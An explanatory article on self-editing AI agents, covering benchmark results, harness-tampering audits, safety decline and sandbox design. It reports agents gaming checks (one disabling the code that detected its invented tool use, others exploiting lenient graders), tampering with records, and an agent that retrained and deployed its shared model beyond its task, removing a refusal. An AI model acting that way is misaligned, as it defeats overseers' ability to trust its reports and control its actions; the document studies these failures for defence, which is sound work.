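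Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley–Gödel Machine, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent for all three. The two rivals searched with the results of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The other benchmarks, with 50 tasks each, played no part in any search:

| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
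| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, keeping the best-scoring copy | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without the script checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The rivals gained 27 to 28 points on the tasks they had used and almost nothing on the others, as we would expect if they had adapted to those tasks. But ELITE gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Pro without using any results from it, so general improvements could have produced most of the rivals' gain there. The version that tested all seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best scored even higher on that benchmark, but scored below the starting agent on Polyglot.

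ELITE's gains on the other benchmarks are small, about five tasks on SWE-bench Verified and three on Polyglot. The results for ELITE and both competing methods are averages over three searches each, but every search used the same test tasks. The version that kept the best-scoring copy ran only once.

ELITE was also much cheaper. A search took about 5 hours and cost $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran 810 task attempts. (The systems ran different numbers of jobs in parallel, so the times aren't a strict comparison.)

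Script checks and the model's reading of the code take the place of scores. Without the script checks, the agent ended up worse than it started. But they test only whether the program works, and they are sometimes wrong. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the scripts rejected 7 of 48 copies, six of them by mistake. In the first round that produced an accepted version, one copy solved only 3.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the other six solved 77% to 83%. The combined version solved 81.7%, so the bad copy did little harm.

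Reading the code works best for faults a programmer would recognise, such as a missing exit code, and the basic starting agent had several of these. ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established harness, raising its SWE-bench Pro score with Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.7% to 83.3% in a single run. Faults that depend on how the model behaves during long tasks are harder to find by reading the code. GPT-5.6 Luna's code for deleting old messages ran without errors but removed the user's requests, and it could easily have passed checks like ELITE's.

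The method also doesn't guarantee that any particular edit will help. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined, five accepted updates raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 86.7% overall, but two of the five lowered it. The researchers found this by testing the versions after the search had ended. Someone who ran ELITE on a working agent without such tests would have used the two worse versions without knowing they were worse.

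## What goes wrong when an agent can edit the code that checks it

Testing every version afterwards, as Ren and colleagues did with ELITE, exposes a bad update only if the tests and records still work. An agent that can edit its own code may have changed some of them, perhaps unintentionally. For example, tidying the code that writes logs can break a check that depends on those logs.

Developers put a rule into code so that it holds on every turn, but an agent that can edit the code can delete the rule. Suppose an agent must ask for permission before each payment. If the rule is written in the prompt and the model follows it 98% of the time, the agent skips the request about once in 50 payments. If the rule is a coded check and an edit deletes it, nothing makes the agent ask before any payment. An agent that can edit its prompt can delete a written rule too, but developers tend to use code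 for the rules that matter most. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that evaluation rewards losing such rules whenever the score leaves out safety.

Each new version starts as a copy of its parent, so it inherits the parent's faults. If each later edit has a 2% chance of removing a particular fault, the fault has about a 67% chance of surviving 20 edits (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Small losses also build up. The same paper gives the example of an agent that becomes 1% less compliant with safety rules in each generation, which makes it about 40% less compliant after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The paper assumes the 1% rather than measuring it, but a loss that small is easy to miss when a test compares each version only with its parent.

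Text can also pass on faults. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) reports tests of 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method in which some of the training tasks were malicious. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, loaded them in later sessions in 19, and caused harm with them in 15. The numbers fall because a saved skill can do harm only after an agent loads and uses it.

A useful edit can also contain a harmful line. MOSS's repair added 177 lines, and Xu's system allowed up to 500 in its first round. Most systems accept or reject the whole edit. Suppose 199 lines of an edit raise the success rate by 7 points and one more line removes the request for permission before a payment. If the benchmark includes no payments, the edit still scores 7 points higher. Skills can also combine good and bad steps, though they are easier to review.

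### A perfect score without a cure

An appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a case in which the score rose but the fault remained. In long conversations, the model behind the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), sometimes made up tool use. For example, it would write that it had run the tests and they had all passed, when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to search for a harness that would prevent this.

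The search ran for 150 rounds and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned one point on a task if its logs contained no invented tool use, and a second if it also used real tools in all its calls to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits to the original, but it still invented tool use. Its last edit had disabled something the scoring needed to detect this fault, although the instructions told the agent to leave that part alone. A system that kept only the top scorer would have wrongly chosen this agent over the runner-up, which scored 1.67 without doing this. The runner-up's ancestors had improved the agent's record-keeping and then tried several ways of removing invented results, and the fault did become less of a problem.

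Zhang and colleagues hid the detection code from the agents while the agents edited themselves, and found that misleading scores were more common without this precaution. But hiding the code wasn't enough, because the code relied on records that the agent's own program produced.

The agent optimised the measure without solving the problem, which is called "objective hacking". The score was wrong whether or not the model intended to cheat, and it may not have. The edit looks like an ordinary reorganisation of the code, and an engineer could have made the same change by mistake.

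### Tampering without regard to intent

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how often such edits occur across several systems. They list seven obligations for five operations: running, evaluating, selecting and recording versions, and passing material on to later rounds. For example, a record must match what happened, an action must stay within its permitted limits, and a set of results must be complete.

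An edit counts as harness tampering if it breaks one of these obligations. The auditor decides by comparing the code before and after the edit, regardless of what the model intended or whether the edit raised the score. The definition therefore covers both an edit that deliberately falsifies a score and one that mistakenly files a result under the wrong version. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether people can trust the records, since both edits make them wrong. But a high rate of harness tampering doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of cheating.

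Real edits don't come with correct labels, so Wang and colleagues made test cases for which they knew the answers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for workflows written as code. The two edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one of them broke an obligation. Wang and colleagues then tested ten auditors, eight of which were language models with only a prompt to guide them. The table gives results for four of the eight when they had to find the tampering themselves:

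| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |

They chose Luna to audit the real runs because it did fairly well at about 3% of Sol's cost.

### How often the auditor flagged real edits

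Luna read the changes from the published runs of five systems. The systems included ADAS, Hu and colleagues' 2024 search over Python programs, and ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits the files it works on but not its own harness.

| System | Rounds flagged | Findings per round | Findings carried by the final best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | not known |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
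| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column is an average over runs. For ADAS, the published records don't show which agent descended from which.

These are a model's findings, not confirmed cases. Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless planted edits, and one round can contain many edits. If a round has 20 harmless edits and Luna judges each independently with that error rate, the chance that it flags at least one is

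1 − (1 − 0.063)²⁰ ≈ 0.73.

That is almost exactly the rate for Hyperagents. The chance is 28% with five harmless edits. Twenty such edits would also produce 20 × 0.063 ≈ 1.3 false findings on average, more than Luna reported per round for any of the systems. So false alarms alone could produce rates like these if the changes were large enough.

The real error rate may be lower, because the harmless planted edits were made to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits probably don't. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it probably missed some real cases too.

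The share of Luna's findings that are correct depends heavily on how common tampering is. If 5 of every 100 edits were tampering, Luna would find about 4 of them and also flag about 6 of the 95 harmless edits, so roughly 38% of its findings would be correct. If 20 of every 100 were tampering, about 75% would be correct. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings on real edits by hand, but they give the details only in their supplementary materials.

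The broad definition also helps explain an apparent conflict with the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour after Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' code changes. An accidental fault in a log can count as tampering without being harmful or malicious.

### Why the rates don't isolate code access

Editing more of the code doesn't seem to be the main cause of tampering. ADAS has the highest rate of all, although its proposer writes only one Python function inside a fixed framework, while an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit its whole repository. AFlow, which also writes workflows as code, has the lowest rate. Luna flagged a larger share of rounds in ScientistOne, which doesn't edit its harness at all, than in AFlow.

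This comparison can't isolate the effect of code access, because the systems also had different tasks, models and numbers of rounds, and larger edits give the auditor more lines to flag. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run the same system under each condition and vary only what it may edit.

Of the findings for Hyperagents, 59% concerned evaluation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain that the agents could not edit the official evaluator, so these findings presumably concern evaluation code in the agents' own repositories, such as the tracker that one agent wrote to compare versions. A fault in that code does not corrupt the official score, but it can mislead the model when it writes the next edit.

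In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the findings concerned record-keeping. All these shares are rough because Luna identified the right operation in only 40.2% of the planted tampering cases, with missed cases counted as wrong.

### What the final agents inherited

The audit's most direct evidence of inheritance comes from the problems it found in the final agents. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some of these problems entered the best agent's ancestry within the first ten rounds and remained until the end of runs of 80 to 100 rounds, even though parents were chosen by their scores.

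It is harder to tell whether the search favoured tampering or merely failed to remove it. If no later edit removed any findings, five or six edits at the average rate for Hyperagents would produce 5.2 findings, and three at the average rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine would produce 3.5. A best agent may have more ancestors than that, so its line of descent may contain no more findings per edit than the branches the search abandoned. Comparing those two rates would show whether tampering helped an agent win.

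AFlow and ScientistOne also had less time to accumulate findings, because they ran for at most 20 rounds. False alarms carry over too, so if Luna wrongly flags a harmless line in round 3, the final agent still counts as carrying a finding.

An early fault can do more damage than a late one because more versions inherit it. Average scores may not reveal the damage. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that severe losses of ability tended to occur in a few runs, so the average could improve while those agents got much worse. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that contaminated test tasks can leave lasting faults in an agent's successors, though not with every model or system.

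### Safety can decline without harness edits

Keeping an agent away from its harness code does not prevent all of these problems. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that safety declined when agents changed their memory, tools or workflows, and also when models changed their own weights by training themselves.

In the memory test, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary programming tasks from SWE-bench and wrote notes on the strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With its notes in the context, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. The experiment had no control in which the model read other text of similar length, so some of the drop in refusals may come from a long context full of coding advice and not from the particular lessons.

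Another test simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed, although its code had not changed.

To test how agents create and use tools, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to create a tool, and the second required care in using it. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of these, the tool itself was faulty. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check, so inspecting the tool's code would not have caught the problem.

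The workflow test used AFlow, the system with the lowest rate of tampering findings. After AFlow had optimised a workflow for coding tasks, refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers independently and then had a model combine or choose among them, and this last step tended to favour the more detailed answer. A refusal is rarely the most detailed. If the workflow refused only when all three attempts did, and the attempts were independent, the refusal rate would be

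0.363³ ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. Real attempts at the same request aren't fully independent, so this is only a rough explanation. But it shows how an edit can leave every record and score accurate and still make an agent much less safe. An audit for harness tampering could find nothing wrong with it.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the results compare an agent only before and after its changes. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared newer agents with copies that did not change themselves. The agents worked as personal assistants, with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Each could edit only its instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its tools and skills. The later tests checked whether a lesson from one task caused harm in another, for example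 by revealing private details to the wrong person.

The agents that had changed their tools and skills failed 55.8% of the safety tests, compared with 38.8% for changed instructions and 37.1% for changed memory procedures. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Das and colleagues argue that tools are especially vulnerable because an agent can repeat an error in a tool each time it runs it.

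The choice of model made at least as much difference. With changes to memory, Grok 4.3 failed 18.8% of the tests and Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0%. The tools category also includes written procedures, and none of the three categories corresponds to editing the whole harness, so these results don't cleanly compare text with code.

The failure rates are also far higher than a typical user would see, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the changed agent failed and the unchanged copy passed. Across all the tests they tried during the search, the changed agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged copies 24%. That 8-point gap is a fairer estimate of the effect, though the search still aimed to produce failures. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (October 2026) concludes that nobody has established how often agents become less safe when no attacker is involved.

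Faults in tools were also harder to detect from the model's reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning and tried to stop harmful answers. It stopped about 90% of them when the agent had changed its instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% when the agent had changed its tools. The reasoning could look harmless because the fault was in the tool and caused harm only when the tool ran.

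## Which code should stay out of the agent's reach

Monitoring catches only some of the harm that an agent's edits cause, so designers also decide in advance which code the agent can't edit. This protects that code from bad edits, but the agent can't repair it either, so a fault there lasts until a person fixes it.

Self-editing systems draw this line in different places. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, describes a design with three layers. The model edits the harness it uses to play text-based games, and it can also edit the strategy code that guides those edits. The code that rewrites the strategy never changes. The table compares this design with five others:

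| System | What the agent may edit | What stays fixed | What decides on an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | Chosen settings and functions in one harness file | The rest of the program and the scoring | An automatic test on two groups of tasks |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, notes and the procedure for proposing edits | A kernel with the grading, version history and spending limits; credentials | Automatic tests; a person reviews unusually large gains |
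| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's whole code repository | The diagnosis step, the choice of parents and the scoring | An automatic test that the new version runs and can still edit code |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | The harness and the strategy for rewriting it | The outermost layer, the scoring and the split of tasks | The model, using the scores |
| Multi-task self-evolving harness (Xu) | Every file in the harness | The interface that calls the model, runs commands and records runs; the scoring | A size limit, a check on which files changed and a trial run |
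| Hyperagents | The whole agent program, including the code that proposes edits | The choice of parents and the scoring | New versions join the archive after scoring |

The order is only a rough guide to how much each agent can change. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent can rewrite its entire program, but it can't edit the procedure for proposing edits, as the Infinity Machine's agent can.

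All six systems keep the official scoring fixed and differ mainly in what other code the agent can change. In Hyperagents, even the scoring is fixed partly for convenience. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change how it chooses parents and evaluates agents. They fixed how parents are chosen in their main experiments to isolate the effect of the other edits, and they report early tests in which the system could change that too.

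### Reasons to fix more, and reasons to fix less

*Infinity Machine* lets its research agent edit anything it could have a good reason to change, except whatever would let it change its own grade. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) similarly recommends keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. The logs need protection because a sound grader still gives a wrong score if it reads a false record. This is how one Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score without fixing its fault. The Infinity Machine's kernel therefore records tool calls itself and never relies on an agent's account of what it ran.

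Edits are also easier to check when the agent can change only a small part of its code. In Self-Harness, a reviewer could understand one accepted edit for MiniMax M2.5 in seconds. The starting file included a limit on the number of tool messages, which was switched off. The edit switched it on, set it to 50 and added a message telling the agent to stop repeating itself and take the smallest remaining step.

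But the setting was available only because the designers had thought of it. Xu objects that deciding in advance which parts an agent can edit leaves no room for mechanisms outside those categories. For example, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues left out the Terminal-Bench tasks that needed image input because Self-Harness's starting harness didn't support it. In Xu's system, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its harness's code for viewing images and did better on tasks that used them.

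Xu also argues that many fixed steps make up for weaknesses in current models and may become unnecessary as models improve. Yet in early trials with no limit on new lines, the harness filled up with patterns that each fitted only one task, so Xu added a limit. Similarly, Shah and Kathrotia report that rewriting a whole harness at once tends to overfit or to break one part while fixing another, and they recommend editing one module at a time. Both remedies limit the size or scope of each edit without requiring any file to be permanently out of reach.

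The Infinity Machine shows a drawback of code that the agent can't change. Because of a bug in the kernel, the system never saved the lessons from its first 16 research runs to memory. The agent didn't have permission to fix the bug, so its human operator fixed it.

The kernel also assigned each run a named strategy. When a task started from a solution that already matched the record, agents with the "conservative" strategy just returned that solution. The operator replaced the strategies for maths problems by hand, and the next session improved a bound in quantum information from 12 to 10. The operator's notes had also suggested the direction that worked, so the new strategies don't fully account for the improvement. The strategies don't affect grading, so under the system's own rule the agent could have been allowed to edit them. The paper names allowing this as the obvious next step.

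The kernel's limits can also block useful edits. The system has tested only one change it wrote for itself, which added four lessons to its notes. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one group of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the cost doubled. The kernel allows the cost to rise by at most 50%, so it rejected the change. The gain could also have been noise, since it came from a single run. All of the system's research results therefore came from its starting version and provide no evidence that an agent can improve itself behind a fixed kernel.

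An agent that can't repair a fault can still report it. Two agents working on a circuit problem found that the checking program in their task folder crashed because someone had left placeholders in it. They worked around the fault and told the operator. Operators can therefore prevent agents from changing the grading code and still learn of faults in it, if they read the agents' reports.

### How isolation works and where it stops

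Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox with only the files and network connections it needs. The Infinity Machine creates a new sandbox for each agent and each grading run. The network is off by default, and the system files are read-only. The sandbox doesn't contain the hidden tests or credentials, so the agent can't leak those credentials, regardless of its prompt or code.

An agent can exploit a weak grader without leaving its sandbox. In one task, agents had to build the smallest possible transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers, and the grader counted the model's parameters. One agent turned four of the five parameters into constants in the Python code, so the grader counted only one. The agent did this without editing the grader or reading any hidden files. The operator then changed the grader to count such constants as parameters. The paper reports four cases of agents exploiting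 lenient graders, usually within one round.

Many useful agents also need to act outside the sandbox. Fu and colleagues describe three levels of permission. At the first, the agent can only read. At the second, it can edit files and run tests inside the sandbox. At the third, it can use the network and credentials, deploy software, publish packages, delete files and rewrite a code repository's history. They say third-level actions should need a person's approval.

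They also recommend human approval before activating any harness edit that changes permissions, network access, credentials, deployment or the rules for human review. The review rules belong on the list because an edit that removed the approval step would let later edits take effect without approval.

### What rollback can't undo

The system rolls back an edit by switching to an earlier version it has kept. The Infinity Machine stores its version history in the kernel, so the agent can't delete a version it may need later.

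Rollback restores the old program but doesn't undo what the new version did. Suppose an agent answers 200 emails a day, and a new version misstates the refund policy. If someone notices after three days, the old version can answer later emails correctly, but 600 customers may already have the wrong information.

A fault can also survive a rollback in stored data. MOSS attaches the same user data to whichever version it starts. If the faulty version saved a mistaken note in the agent's memory, the restored version will read it. A complete recovery would also have to find and remove whatever the faulty version wrote, without deleting the user's own work from the same period.

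The Infinity Machine avoids part of this problem by banning actions that reach the outside world. Its agents can't publish anything, and the operator made every public post and data deposit. The ban works for a research system whose final product is a report, but not for an assistant that answers customers. The assistant's developers could instead have a person check the first messages from each new version before they go out.

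### When automatic checks replace a person

MOSS needs its user's approval before installing a new version, but a user who can't read code has little basis for refusing. In The Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, an agent chooses a research problem and writes the program that will grade the solutions. Three automatic checks replace human approval of that program. Edits to the harness go through the separate tests in the table instead.

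In the first check, the kernel runs the grading program on cases with known answers. In the second, another agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the program would accept, and the kernel tests each one. It also checks that the problem is still open. In the third, after the search, an agent that has never seen the grading program writes its own and uses it to test the best solution.

The second check caught an error in the first of three autonomous runs that could have led the system to report a known result as new. The agent that chose the problem had given the record for a certain error-correcting code as 215 words, but the checking agent found a public code with 223.

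All three checks missed a serious fault in the second run. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparators as possible, and the record was 180. A solution with n comparators should have received a score of

(186 − n) / 11,

so that fewer comparators earned more. The agent had reversed the range, and the kernel instead calculated

(n − 175) / 11.

The record therefore scored 0.455, while a record-breaking solution with 179 comparators would have scored only 0.364. The system would have treated the better solution as worse and left it out of the final report. No agent found such a solution, so the fault did no harm.

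The checks had tested whether the grading program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether better solutions scored higher. Giving the program two valid solutions and comparing their scores would have exposed the error. A person might have missed it too. The operator made the same mistake on a chip-design task, but noticed it before any agent started work.

### Whether human review keeps pace

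Claude Code is largely written with Claude Code, and people review the changes. This lets people control what goes into the agent's next version, but only if they have time to read the code it writes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose developers used the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it joins the main program. The company reached the target in April 2026. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

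The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there are now 310. If the shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose only from 39 to about 65.

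The evidence on quality is more reassuring. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers didn't make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. Reviewers also didn't give AI-written code less attention than other code. He and colleagues found that, among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

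But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, such as a deleted request for permission. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on how much its developers could use the tools, so its experience may not be typical.

Public code raises similar concerns. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub dataset received no review. Most of the reviews that did happen came from AI agents. When people took part, they often gave the agent instructions rather than judging the change independently.

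*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI repositories of 224 organisations. Humans reviewed pull requests with signs of AI use less often than the rest, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI use was detectable in the data, and later fell below 30%. Agents therefore can't account for all of the difference between this group and other developers.

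None of the three studies measured how carefully people review an agent's changes to its own harness, but they suggest that a rule requiring human review of every edit will be hard to keep as the number of edits grows. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person. For a self-editing agent, the list from Fu et al. is a sensible starting point. Reviewers could focus on edits that affect permissions, credentials and review rules, and leave the wording of a skill to automatic tests. The system would have to sort edits by the files and functions they touch, because the agent's description of an edit could be wrong.

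### The agent that replaced its own model

None of the six systems in the table changes the model's weights. An agent can't change the weights of a rented model, but a company that runs an open-weights model on its own machines has to block such changes itself.

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes what can happen when an agent can reach code it shouldn't. Irregular used the same model to power a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated ordinary requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented for the test. At first, it got none of the test queries right.

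Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions didn't mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. It traced the problem to the model that it shared with the application, trained that model further and installed the result. The new model then powered both the application and future copies of the agent.

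From an engineer's point of view, this was a reasonable repair, since a model that has never seen a language may well need training to write it. But the repair reached far beyond the application. In further tests, Irregular showed that a model updated this way could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. Training by the agent also removed a refusal that the model had previously learned. These changes affected every service that used the model.

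Agents proposed training more often when they had the tools and weights, and less often when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Agents using capable models sometimes proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they completed the whole replacement less reliably. Irregular had deliberately given the agent everything it needed, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary companies. The instructions contained no explicit ban, so the experiment also doesn't show that an agent would ignore one.

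The experiment shows that a narrow-sounding task doesn't keep an agent's changes narrow. "Fix the incorrect outputs" describes a result, and the agent can pursue it with any method its permissions allow. Likewise, documentation that calls the harness kernel's files unchangeable won't protect them if the agent's shell can write to them.

Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify the model at all and on how people evaluate and approve the new version. To do this, the company could give the agent a read-only copy of the weights and let it train a candidate in a sandbox. An account the agent can't use would install the candidate after approval. The agent could still propose the same repair, but it couldn't deploy the new model by itself. Even then, the company would need to keep the old weights, and restoring them wouldn't take back any secret the new model had already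 revealed to a user.
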